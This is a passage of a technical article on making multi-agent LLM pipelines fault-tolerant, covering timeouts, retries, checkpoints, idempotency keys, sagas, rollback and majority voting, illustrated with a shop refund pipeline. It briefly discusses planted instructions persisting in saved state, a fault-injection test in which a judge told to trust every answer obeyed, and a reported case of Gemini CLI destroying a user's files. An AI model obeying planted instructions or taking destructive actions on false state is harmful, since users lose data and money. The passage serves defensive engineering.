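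A timeout that is too long leaves the orchestrator waiting for a crashed subagent, while one that is too short cuts off working calls and creates retries, which can turn a small slowdown into an outage. The Amazon Builders' Library suggests choosing an acceptable share of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the timeout at the response time that 99.9% of calls meet.

This works less well for agents, whose response time depends on how much they write and how many tools they call. LangChain offers two limits for a LangGraph step. A run timeout caps the total time of an attempt, and an idle timeout stops an attempt that shows no progress, such as new text or a tool call, for a set period. The idle timeout catches a stalled connection without cutting off a long answer, but it misses an agent stuck in a loop, because that agent keeps producing text. A pipeline therefore needs both.

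Neither a retry limit nor a per-attempt timeout limits the total time a task can take. LangGraph restarts the clock for each attempt, so three attempts with a 30-second timeout can take 90 seconds plus the waits between them. A deadline solves this by setting a time by which the whole request must finish, and the orchestrator passes that time to every subagent.

Suppose the shop promises a reply within 60 seconds and the order lookup takes 25. The orchestrator reserves 5 seconds to write to the customer and gives the policy subagent the remaining 30. If that subagent hits a rate limit with 10 seconds left and would have to wait 16, it should report the problem immediately. A subagent that started its own 60-second clock could keep working and spending money after the orchestrator had stopped waiting for its result.

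### When the answer is wrong

Waiting helps when the cause of a failure goes away on its own. Reasoning errors rarely go away on their own, because an agent given the same instructions and reports tends to repeat its mistake. Suppose the policy subagent decides 95% of refunds correctly and the verifier catches every error. If each attempt fails independently, a second attempt raises the success rate to 99.75%. If the subagent always gets the same 5% of cases wrong, retrying leaves the rate at 95%.

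Real tasks fall between these extremes, and the experiment by Huang and colleagues showed how much the benefit of simply trying again varies by kind of task. When trying again doesn't work, the orchestrator has to change something.

A retry can start with a fresh context. In the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building applications on Claude Code, a new subagent normally starts without any earlier conversation, while a resumed one keeps its full history (*Subagents in the SDK*). Resuming keeps completed work after a crash, but after a reasoning error it also keeps the faulty reasoning, so a new subagent is the better choice. But even a new subagent won't help if the mistake is in the input, such as an incorrect order report.

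The orchestrator can also pass the error to the next attempt. LangChain recommends this for tool errors that the model can correct. LlamaIndex, another agent framework, gives each retry the last exception so the step can, for example, widen a search.

The best measurements come from Jia and colleagues, who injected faults into several systems running on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. One was MetaGPT, whose agents write software in a fixed sequence. After a badly formatted tool call or a wrong argument, MetaGPT could usually use the error message to write a new call, and it still solved over 90% of the tasks it had solved without faults. Plausible false statements trigger no error message, and when they were injected, MetaGPT solved 45.3% of those tasks with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3. The two kinds of fault differ in other ways too, so the missing error message may explain only part of the gap.

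The remaining option is to switch to a different model. The MetaGPT result suggests that a stronger model repairs more errors, but Jia and colleagues found a case where a stronger model did much worse. In Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables, they instructed the judge to trust every answer without checking, and then inserted errors. The system retained 70.6% of its solved tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5, which followed the bad instruction more strictly. Switching to a stronger model is therefore a poor remedy when the instructions are wrong.

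Jia and colleagues compared whole systems running on one model or the other. They did not test switching models after a failed attempt, or compare switching with giving feedback or starting a fresh context, so the order in which to try these remedies is a matter of judgement. The number of attempts should stay small, because each new attempt is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer.

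### Loops and runaway spending

An agent can get stuck in a loop even when every call succeeds, as when the order subagent looks up the same order a hundred times. Ordinary code can catch exact repeats, for example by refusing to run a query a third time if it has returned the same result twice. When Jia and colleagues duplicated MetaGPT's messages or sent them back to the agent that wrote them, the system still solved over 93% of the tasks it had solved before, because its code removes duplicates and detects cycles. An agent that rewords its query each time would get past a check for exact repeats, so a pipeline also needs fixed limits.

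The simplest limit on runaway work is a limit on steps. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists no default limit on turns or spending for the Claude Agent SDK, where a turn is one pass through the loop. A developer who sets a turn limit has to include a turn for the final answer. According to Anthropic's current documentation, an agent that needs five turns of tool calls needs a limit of six. With a limit of five, it stops with an error and no answer.

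Delegation makes costs grow faster. If an agent starts five subagents, each of those starts five more, and the next layer does the same, the tree contains 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents. Products limit this growth in different ways:

- The Claude Agent SDK allows three layers of subagents and 20 running at once by default, according to Anthropic.
- OpenAI's multi-agent interface sets no fixed limit on depth but by default allows only three active subagents across the whole tree.
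- OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, allows each agent five active children by default. It also has a depth setting, without which this rule alone would permit the tree of 155.

A limit on how many subagents run at once does not limit how many run in total. Claude Code sets no maximum for a session, so it could start thousands of subagents, 20 at a time. Only a spending cap limits the bill, and only approximately. Anthropic explains that Claude Code can count a response's cost only after the response arrives, and that subagents still running when the cap is reached can spend more before they stop. If 20 subagents are running when a $5 cap is reached, and each finishes a response costing $0.10, the bill could reach about $7.

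Instructions are a weak substitute for such limits. Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, and Claude Code's standard prompt tells it not to start subagents unless someone asks. Anthropic still advises developers to enforce limits in software, because the model may not follow the instruction.

### What frameworks do by default

Reaching a limit can cause a failure if the pipeline loses the work it has already done. In the forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer using OpenAI's Agents SDK describes an agent that hit its turn limit after apparently completing some work. The developer could not retrieve the last result, and one more attempt raised the same error. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes an optional handler that returns a prepared answer at the limit, such as a message that the agent could not finish. In the refund pipeline, that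 message would also have to state whether the customer had already received the money.

The table shows what three frameworks do by default. The OpenAI entry is based on documentation from February 2026, and the other two on documentation from November 2026.

| Framework | When a subagent or step fails | When time runs out | At the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The error ends the run. | No time limit applies unless the developer sets one, which works only for asynchronous steps. A timeout then counts as an error. | The run ends with a GraphRecursionError. |
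| OpenAI Agents SDK | Malformed model output, such as a broken tool call, raises an exception. | A tool that exceeds its configured limit raises an exception if the developer has chosen that setting. | The run ends with a MaxTurnsExceeded exception. |
| Claude Agent SDK | If an API error ends the subagent, the orchestrator receives an error message or partial output with a note that the work is incomplete. | The developer can set a timeout for API requests. | No limit applies by default. If the developer sets one for a subagent, its output comes back marked as partial, and the orchestrator can resume it. |

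The Claude Agent SDK comes closest to graceful degradation, since the orchestrator keeps the partial work and is warned that it is incomplete. The orchestrator must still pass that warning on to the user. LangGraph's behaviour is safer than silently continuing, but it discards more work unless the developer adds an error handler. For a *GraphRecursionError*, LangChain suggests raising the limit if the run needs more steps. This is appropriate for a long task but not for a loop, which LangChain names as the likely cause when the developer did not expect many steps.

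LangGraph developers also have to repeat their settings in nested graphs because, as LangChain notes, a parent graph's default retries, timeouts and error handlers don't carry over. If the order subagent is its own graph, a dropped database connection can end its run without a retry, even if every step of the orchestrator has a retry policy.

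## Saving progress, resuming and undoing actions

Retries can fix a failed call, but they can't recover finished work that is lost when the orchestrator crashes. AWS warns that if an orchestrator keeps its state only in memory, its failure disrupts every agent at once. The usual protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the pipeline's state from which work can resume.

Checkpoints matter most in long runs. If each of n steps finishes without a crash with probability p, a pipeline that starts over after every crash needs on average this many step attempts:

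attempts = (1 − pⁿ) / [pⁿ(1 − p)]

If each step of an n-step task succeeds with probability p, and the task saves a checkpoint after every step, it needs an average of n/p step attempts to finish. Without checkpoints, a crash sends the task back to the first step. At p = 0.95, checkpoints reduce the average only slightly for a ten-step refund, from 13.4 attempts to 10.5, but they reduce it from about 3,360 to 105 for a 100-step research task. These figures assume that crashes are independent and that each one is detected.

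### What runs again after a crash

One approach is to save snapshots. LangGraph saves the state after each super-step, a round in which all the scheduled nodes run, possibly in parallel. In the refund pipeline, the order and message subagents could share a super-step. If the message subagent fails after the order subagent has finished, LangGraph keeps the order report and reruns only the message subagent.

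According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a resumed LangGraph run restarts from the beginning of the unfinished node, not from the line of code where it stopped. A node that pays the customer and then drafts a letter would therefore pay again if the draft failed. LangChain advises developers to wrap each such action in a task, so that LangGraph can look up the saved result instead of repeating the action.

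The other approach is to keep a log of events and replay it. Temporal, a workflow engine that many agent frameworks now support, separates workflow code, which must always take the same path given the same results, from activities, which do everything else. With the framework Pydantic AI, for example, model requests run as activities, as Pydantic explains. A 2025 talk published by AI Engineer describes how Temporal recovers when a worker, the process that runs the code, disappears. In the refund pipeline, recovery would go like this:

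1. The workflow requests the order report, the message report and the policy decision. Temporal logs each request and each result, including the decision to pay $60.
2. The worker crashes.
3. Another worker runs the workflow code from the top. Whenever the code requests an activity that already has a result, Temporal supplies the logged result without running the activity.
4. The code reaches the first activity without a result, and real work resumes there.

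Replay works only if the model's earlier outputs come from the log. If the second worker called the policy subagent again, the subagent might refuse the refund or approve a different amount. The code would then depart from the path in the log, and the shop might send a refusal to a customer it had already paid. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs often end in different states, which shows the risk is real. Reusing the outputs also avoids paying for the same model calls twice.

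"Replay" means something different in LangGraph, where replaying from an earlier checkpoint runs the later nodes again, with new model and API calls. To continue after a crash, a developer must resume from the latest checkpoint instead.

### How four systems store and resume state

The table compares LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework, Temporal and Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents. It draws mainly on LangChain's *Checkpointers*, Microsoft's documentation, Temporal's *Durable AI* and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

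| System | What it saves | How a run resumes | What runs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The graph's state after each super-step, plus the output of each finished node | The application calls the graph with the same thread ID and no new input. | The unfinished node, from its beginning |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | The state of every component, waiting messages and shared data after each super-step | The application supplies a checkpoint ID. | The unfinished super-step |
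| Temporal | A log of activities and their results | Automatically, on another worker | The workflow code, using logged results, and any unfinished activity |
| Claude Managed Agents | A log of everything that happened in the session | A new harness loads the log by session ID. | The agent loop, from the last logged event |

The most important difference among systems that save progress is whether the system or the developer's code detects a crash. In early 2026, Schneider argued in *Still Not Durable* that LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and three similar products save state but leave failure detection and restarting to the developer. After a crash, the checkpoint goes unused until another program resumes the run. Schneider also found that two processes could resume the same Microsoft checkpoint at once. He co-founded Diagrid and recommends a competing system, Dapr Workflows, but Microsoft's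 and LangChain's own instructions also have the application start the resumed run. Developers can get automatic recovery by running LangGraph nodes as Temporal activities, as Temporal's *LangGraph integration* describes.

Schneider is most critical of Strands Agents, which saves every message, but a transcript alone isn't enough to resume a task reliably. After a crash, a new agent receives the old conversation but no indication that a task was in progress, so it may repeat or skip steps.

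Settings also affect how much work a crash destroys. LangGraph's "exit" mode saves nothing until the run ends, so a crash loses the whole run. Its "async" mode saves while the next step runs. In Python, "sync" mode waits for each save before starting the next step. In JavaScript, the next step can start before the save finishes even in "sync" mode, so a crash can still lose recent checkpoints. If the first checkpoint never reaches storage, LangGraph cannot distinguish the lost run from one that never started. LangChain suggests recording each accepted request in a separate database before starting the run.

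### Anthropic's experience with long runs

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a research task and sends subagents to search in parallel. Such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, so restarting after an error is expensive and frustrating for users. Anthropic built the system to resume where an error occurred, using retries and regular checkpoints. The system also notifies the agent when a tool is failing and lets it adapt, which Anthropic found works surprisingly well. The lead agent saves its plan outside its context window because the system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens. Anthropic gives no figures for how often runs recover.

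Updating the software can also break runs that started under the old code. Anthropic keeps both versions running and gradually moves traffic to the new one, a method called rainbow deployment. A refund pipeline that waits days for a person's approval would have to keep the old version running that long. LangGraph can now stop a run for an update by finishing the current super-step, saving a checkpoint and exiting. This protects the work, but the new code must still be able to read the old state. According to Schneider, Microsoft Agent Framework rejects a checkpoint if the workflow's structure has changed since it was saved.

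Slow subagents were still a weakness of Anthropic's system in 2025. The lead agent couldn't redirect subagents while they worked, and it had to wait for a whole group to finish, so one slow search could hold up the entire system. Anthropic expected the benefits of letting agents work asynchronously to justify the added complexity, but warned that combining results, keeping state consistent and handling errors would be harder. Deadlines limit the wait without this redesign, but results that aren't ready in time will be missing.

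Anthropic's design for Managed Agents changed what a crash can destroy (InfoQ, 2026). At first, the session log, the harness and the workspace in which Claude runs code shared one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. If it stopped responding, engineers couldn't tell whether the harness had a bug, the network had dropped data or the container had gone offline.

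Anthropic then moved the harness and the log out of the container. If a container fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can request a new container. If the harness fails, another one reads the log and continues. The model can also start before a container is ready, which cut the median time to the first token by roughly 60%.

If the log contains a request to the payment service but no reply, a new harness cannot determine from the log alone whether the customer received the money.

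### A payment that happens twice

In the refund pipeline, a crash at that moment leads to a double payment:

1. The verifier approves $60, and the pipeline saves a checkpoint.
2. The payment subagent calls the payment service, which sends the customer $60.
3. The process crashes before it records the payment.
4. A new process loads the checkpoint, finds the payment step unfinished and runs it. The customer receives a second $60.

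More frequent checkpoints would not solve this, because the payment and its record are in different systems. The pipeline can always crash after updating one but before updating the other. If it recorded the payment first, a crash could leave a record of a refund that the customer never received. Temporal has the same problem. Its *What is idempotency?* explains that Temporal runs each activity "at least once", which means some run twice.

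The solution is to make the payment idempotent, so that requesting it twice has the same effect as requesting it once. Before step 2, the pipeline creates a unique label for this refund, called an idempotency key, and sends it with the request. The payment service stores the key when it pays. When the resumed run sends the same key in step 4, the service finds the stored key and does not pay again, so the customer receives exactly $60.

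Ordinary code, not the model, should create the key once and save it before the first call. In LangGraph's JavaScript version, the code should save the key in the shop's own database, since the payment node can start before the checkpoint reaches storage.

Temporal's *Activity Definition* suggests making a key by combining the ID of the workflow run with the ID of the activity, which stays the same across retries. But if an employee starts a new run for the same complaint, the key changes and the shop pays again. Continuum, a workflow library for the Elixir language, avoids this by naming the key after the external operation, such as the charge for a particular order. A refund key also needs to identify the item. If it contained only the order number, and the shop had already refunded a cracked kettle, a refund for a faulty toaster from the same order would be blocked as a duplicate.

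Keys can also expire. An example on the blog thomedw keeps them for 24 hours, after which the service would treat a repeated request as new. A pipeline that crashed during a refund on Friday evening and resumed on Monday could therefore issue the refund twice. A pipeline that resumes late, or uses a service without keys, should first look for an existing payment. If the search fails or the result is unclear, it should stop and ask a person.

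Mistral's workflow documentation defines idempotency by the observable outcome, so a rerun doesn't have to produce identical text. It may word an internal note differently, but sending the customer a second letter is still a duplicate action, even if the wording differs.

### Sagas

An idempotency key prevents a second payment, but it doesn't help when the first part of a task has succeeded and a later part cannot. A saga handles this case by pairing each step with a compensating action, which reverses or offsets it. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the idea for databases in 1987. If a task consists of steps T₁ to Tₙ with compensating actions C₁ to Cₙ, and step Tⱼ fails, the system runs

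Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

Undoing steps in reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives the example of a trip with a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order, and then looks for a new plan.

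Cancelling everything can be wasteful when another Cologne hotel would do. SagaLLM therefore records which steps depend on which others, and under what conditions, so it can cancel and replan only the affected part. It also saves booking numbers, cancellation terms and the reasons for each decision, because the agent that made a booking may no longer be available to undo it.

A saga gives a weaker guarantee than a database transaction. Other people can see and act on the intermediate state, and cancellation may cost money. A compensating action can also fail, so it needs its own retries and idempotency key. Two-phase commit, the stricter alternative, requires every participant to prepare before any of them finishes the change. Chang and Geng rejected it because it needs more coordination and can leave agents blocked.

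Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on four planning problems and compared it with Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 working alone. One problem was to plan a Thanksgiving dinner for 6 p.m. When a flight was delayed by three hours, Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and moved dinner to 6:30. The original instructions ruled out all three. SagaLLM keeps such constraints in external storage, and separate agents with small contexts check the plan against them.

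In another problem, three friends had to reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and an accident at 1 p.m. tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver, Pat, set off for the airport at 1:05, even though Pat had already picked up the passengers there and left at 12:50. The group would have arrived at 3:55. SagaLLM treats completed actions as fixed and recalculates only the rest of the journey:

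new time = elapsed time + M × remaining time

Here M is the delay factor. Pat had driven 10 minutes of a 40-minute trip to the venue, so the new time is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes, and the group arrives at 2:30. If the car had already passed the accident, there would be no delay.

These tests are weak evidence that SagaLLM is reliable. Chang and Geng report individual schedules, not success rates over repeated runs, and o1 also found a workable plan after the accident. The models are also old. No agent had to cancel a real booking, so the tests provide little evidence about whether compensation works when a company charges a cancellation fee or refuses to cancel. They do illustrate why a pipeline should keep a record of completed actions that the model cannot rewrite.

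### Which actions a pipeline can undo

A saga only works for steps that have a compensating action. Developers can sort a pipeline's actions into three classes before it runs:

| Class | Meaning | Instance in the refund pipeline | What the pipeline should do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The pipeline can restore the earlier state exactly. | The orchestrator marks the case as "under review". | Save the old value. |
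| Compensable | A later action offsets the first, perhaps at a cost. | The shop books a courier to collect the kettle and can cancel for a fee. | Save the booking number and cancellation terms. |
| Irreversible | Nothing the pipeline can do will restore the earlier state. | The customer reads a letter in which the shop admits that the kettle is dangerous. | Check the action and, if the stakes are high, get approval. |

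A charge to a customer is compensable because the shop can refund it. A refund is much harder to take back without the customer's cooperation, so the pipeline should treat it as irreversible.

Preparation can move an action into a safer class. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recommends keeping old versions of data, logging operations before carrying them out and making backups that agents cannot change. A deletion that would otherwise be permanent can then be reversed. An action can also become harder to undo over time, as when a courier's cancellation deadline passes.

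A pause for approval works best right before the first irreversible action, after every automatic check has passed. If the pause came at the start, a person would have to approve a refund before anyone knew the amount. Reversible steps rarely need a pause, and people who get too many requests could start approving them without reading. The shop might automatically approve refunds below $100 that pass the verifier's check, and send larger ones to an employee.

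A pause for approval needs a checkpoint too, since the employee may not answer for days. LangGraph saves the state and resumes when the answer arrives, but it reruns the interrupted node from the beginning. Any action before the pause in that node will happen twice, so the approval should have its own node. The approval request should show the exact amount, order and recipient. After a long wait, the pipeline should check again for earlier refunds, because another employee may have refunded the customer during a phone call.

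### When the checkpoint itself is wrong

A checkpoint saves whatever is in the state, whether or not it is true. If the order subagent reports the list price of $75 as the price paid, the next checkpoint saves the error, and the pipeline restores it after a crash. A durable system makes the error harder to correct because it is designed to reuse recorded outputs. A planted instruction that has reached the message subagent's report also persists, and every resumed agent reads it again.

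Saved state can also contradict the outside world. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder but moved a user's files there as if it existed, which destroyed them. It couldn't reverse the move because its own record placed the files in the nonexistent folder, and restoring that record would have brought back the same error. Vanlightly concludes that recovery should rely on logs, backups and controls outside the agent that made the mistake.

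Microsoft tells developers to treat checkpoint storage as a trust boundary and never to load files that someone may have altered. By default, its framework also loads only certain types of data from a checkpoint, since a malicious file could otherwise run code. These measures protect against altered checkpoints, but they don't detect a false claim if an agent saved it in the normal way.

### Choosing a clean restore point

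A restore point is clean only if it was saved before the first false claim or planted instruction entered the state, which may be long before anyone noticed it. If the shop finds the $75 error during a weekly audit, it must restore the checkpoint saved just before the order subagent ran, not the latest one. LangGraph developers can find it by searching the run's history for the checkpoint that lists the subagent's node as next. The shop must keep checkpoints for at least as long as it usually takes to discover an error.

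When it is unclear which step introduced an error, the pipeline can restore a state saved a few steps before the one the judge identifies. For example, if the step-by-step judge tested in *DeFA* identifies step 20, the state saved before step 17 is clean as long as the error occurred at step 17 or later. On similar logs, up to four in ten restores would still start from a bad state, so the pipeline should check the important facts in the restored state against their original sources.

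After the pipeline returns to an earlier state, it should discard the later model outputs and generate them again. After a crash, it instead reuses the recorded outputs because they are still useful. If the problem was a planted instruction, the pipeline must also remove or isolate the text that contained it. Otherwise, the first agent to read that text will put the instruction back into the state.

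Editing the current state can leave the error in place. LangGraph lets developers change saved values, but LangChain notes that some fields add new values to the old ones instead of replacing them, so a corrected price of $60 could end up in a list beside the original $75. Similarly, an agent that summarizes its context may keep the wrong figure and drop the evidence that would show it was wrong. Managed Agents keeps the original events in its log, so a harness can reread what came before a particular action.

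Rolling back the pipeline doesn't undo actions in the outside world. Suppose the shop has already paid a customer $75, and a rerun correctly decides on $60. If the rerun uses the old idempotency key, the payment service ignores the request, and the pipeline may wrongly record that the customer received $60. If it uses a new key, the customer receives $135 in total. The record of completed payments must therefore stay outside the state that the pipeline rolls back. Before acting again, the pipeline compares that record with the new decision and reports the $15 overpayment to a person.

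False claims may also have spread beyond the checkpoint. According to LangChain, LangGraph keeps long-term memory in a separate store that several conversations can share. Rolling back one conversation leaves that store unchanged. If an agent has saved "this customer paid $75" there, the claim will reappear when the customer makes another request. Each saved fact should include the run and step that produced it, so that the shop can find and delete everything that came from the bad report.

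## Giving the same task to several agents and voting

Retries and checkpoints help only after the pipeline detects a failure, and a wrong answer in the correct format can pass unnoticed. Giving the same task to several agents and comparing their results can expose such an answer. If one order subagent reports that the customer paid $75 and two others report $60, at least one of them is wrong, and the orchestrator can go with the majority. Voting helps less when the agents often make the same mistake.

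### The majority-vote formula

Suppose an odd number n of agents each answer wrongly with probability p, and their errors are independent. The vote goes wrong only if more than half of the agents err. The chance that exactly k of them err is C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of n. Adding up the cases in which a majority errs gives

error = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

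If five agents each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that exactly three err is 0.81%, that exactly four err is 0.045%, and that all five err is 0.001%. The majority is therefore wrong 0.86% of the time, so voting removes more than nine in ten of the errors a single agent would make.

The formula assumes that every agent has the same error rate. It also counts any wrong majority as a failure, which is slightly pessimistic because the wrong agents may disagree with one another. If p is above 50% and the wrong agents tend to agree, adding voters makes the result worse. The formula covers only accidental errors, not a voter that an attacker controls.

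### What correlated errors do to the vote

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, extend the formula with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the agents always err together:

error = ρp + (1 − ρ) × independent error

This assumes two kinds of tasks. On a share ρ of tasks, the agents all succeed or all fail, so the vote is no better than one agent. On the rest, they err independently. With five agents, p = 10% and ρ = 0.3, the error is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.86% = 3.6%. Voting cuts errors by a factor of less than three, compared with almost twelve for independent agents. More voters barely help, because the first term doesn't depend on their number. With thirteen agents, the error is still 3.0%.

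Patel and colleagues present this as an upper bound, but the error can be higher. If tasks vary gradually in difficulty and every agent is more likely to err on the harder ones, the same error rate and correlation can produce a 6.4% error, assuming difficulty follows a beta distribution (a common choice for varying probabilities). The mixture formula is still useful as an illustration.

The same caution applies to the paper's main claim. The Six Sigma Agent splits work into small actions, gives each one to five agents, and adds up to eight more when the agents disagree. Patel and colleagues, who work for the agent company Lyzr, report 3.4 errors per million actions from agents that each err 5% of the time. They derive the figure from the formula for independent errors, so it is a calculation and not a count of observed mistakes. It has several problems:

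- For thirteen independent agents, the formula gives about 1 error per million, not 3.4.
- The extra agents join only after a disagreement. At least four of the first five agents would err in about 30 actions per million, and if they gave the same wrong answer, the system would accept it immediately.
- The paper puts the correlation between model families at 0.08 without describing how its authors measured it. At that value, the mixture formula gives about 4,000 errors per million.
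- The paper says the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, which is an algebra mistake. Thirteen agents would need a correlation below about 0.00005 to reach the target.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages can't replace ρ in the formula, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies, so using more accurate models may not make a panel's vote more accurate.

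Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation itself. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

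effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The panel of nine models was right 72% of the time, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Adding more models with the same correlation of 0.391 could not raise the effective number of independent voters above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The test included many sentences on which people disagree, so a panel may do better on clearer tasks.

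*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern with 15 models. When models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The table compares this vote and Kohli's panel with their best members.

| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
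|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because a developer may not know in advance which model will be best. But it shows that weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

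Voting can't produce a correct answer when every model is wrong. If that happens on a share β of tasks, no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time (Chen, 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*). In that study, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 5.2%. A statistical model built from the correlations between pairs of models predicted a β of only about 2%. A developer therefore has to measure β directly, by running the whole panel on tasks with known answers.

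How often the whole panel fails also depends on the question format. In Chen's test on graduate-level science, at least one model on the panel answered each multiple-choice question correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. Agents usually have to produce an answer instead of choosing from a list, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often a whole panel fails.

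### Mixing models, prompts and temperatures

Using different models reduces the correlation between errors. Chen measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. A vote among three such models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

Majority voting among models of unequal accuracy did worse, on average, than using the best model alone. Across all 455 possible trios from a set of 15 models, the vote scored an average of 2 points below the trio's best model on an easier set of questions and 10 points below on a harder set.

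Choosing models from different families adds little. In Chen's data, the correlation on the easier questions was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On the harder questions, it was 0.40 and 0.38. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a larger difference in correlation but almost no practical benefit. The study used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to judge whether 15 open models treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

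Their formula for two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ explains why:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Making checkers more accurate can help more than making their errors less correlated. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. A false claim will get past both checkers 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each checker's error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%.

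When a panel does contain related models, changing how votes are counted can help. Bugaud (2026) found in *Hidden Clones* that 17 models that answer questions about images were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the best model was right but related models outvoted it. Voting within each family first and then between families raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 percentage points.

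Developers can also select models by how differently they behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well their answers to open-ended prompts compress together, since answers with similar structure take up less space as one file. Under majority voting, groups of five models that this measure rated as diverse gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. This gain is useful, but far smaller than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

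The evidence for varying prompts or temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, is weaker. Kohli's panel was worth about two votes under all three prompts and both temperatures tested. This shows that changing the prompt or temperature for all voters together doesn't help, but not whether giving each voter a different prompt would. Patel and colleagues report that varying the temperature lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.18, but again don't describe how they measured it.

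As with retries, none of these changes helps if every policy subagent reads the same incorrect order report. The vote has to cover the step that reads the order database.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when errors are random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

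Each agent made a single move. It received the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy, and returned the next move and the resulting position. Several agents answered each step independently, and the system accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other.

To find the chance that the correct answer wins, suppose each vote is correct with probability p and otherwise goes to a single rival answer. Any sequence of votes that lets the correct answer win contains k more correct votes than wrong ones. Swapping the correct and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the rival wins, and that sequence is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so

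success per step = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a flawless run. For p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps:

| Lead required (k) | Error per step | Expected errors in the run | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
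| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), which is 3.1 for k = 3 and 4.1 for k = 4. Increasing k from 3 to 4 therefore takes about a third more calls and raises the chance of success from 34% to 99%. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

Requiring a lead can also take fewer calls than polling a fixed panel. If agents err independently 10% of the time, a five-agent vote takes five calls and is wrong 0.86% of the time. Calling agents until one answer leads by three votes takes 3.7 calls on average and is wrong 0.14% of the time. The drawback is delay, because some calls have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

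Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini with k = 3, aiming for a 95% chance of success. Reaching that target with k = 3 requires agents to be right on at least 99.6% of steps, according to the formula. The system completed every move correctly.

It also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair it. Short answers were wrong about 0.1% of the time, but answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding these answers helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

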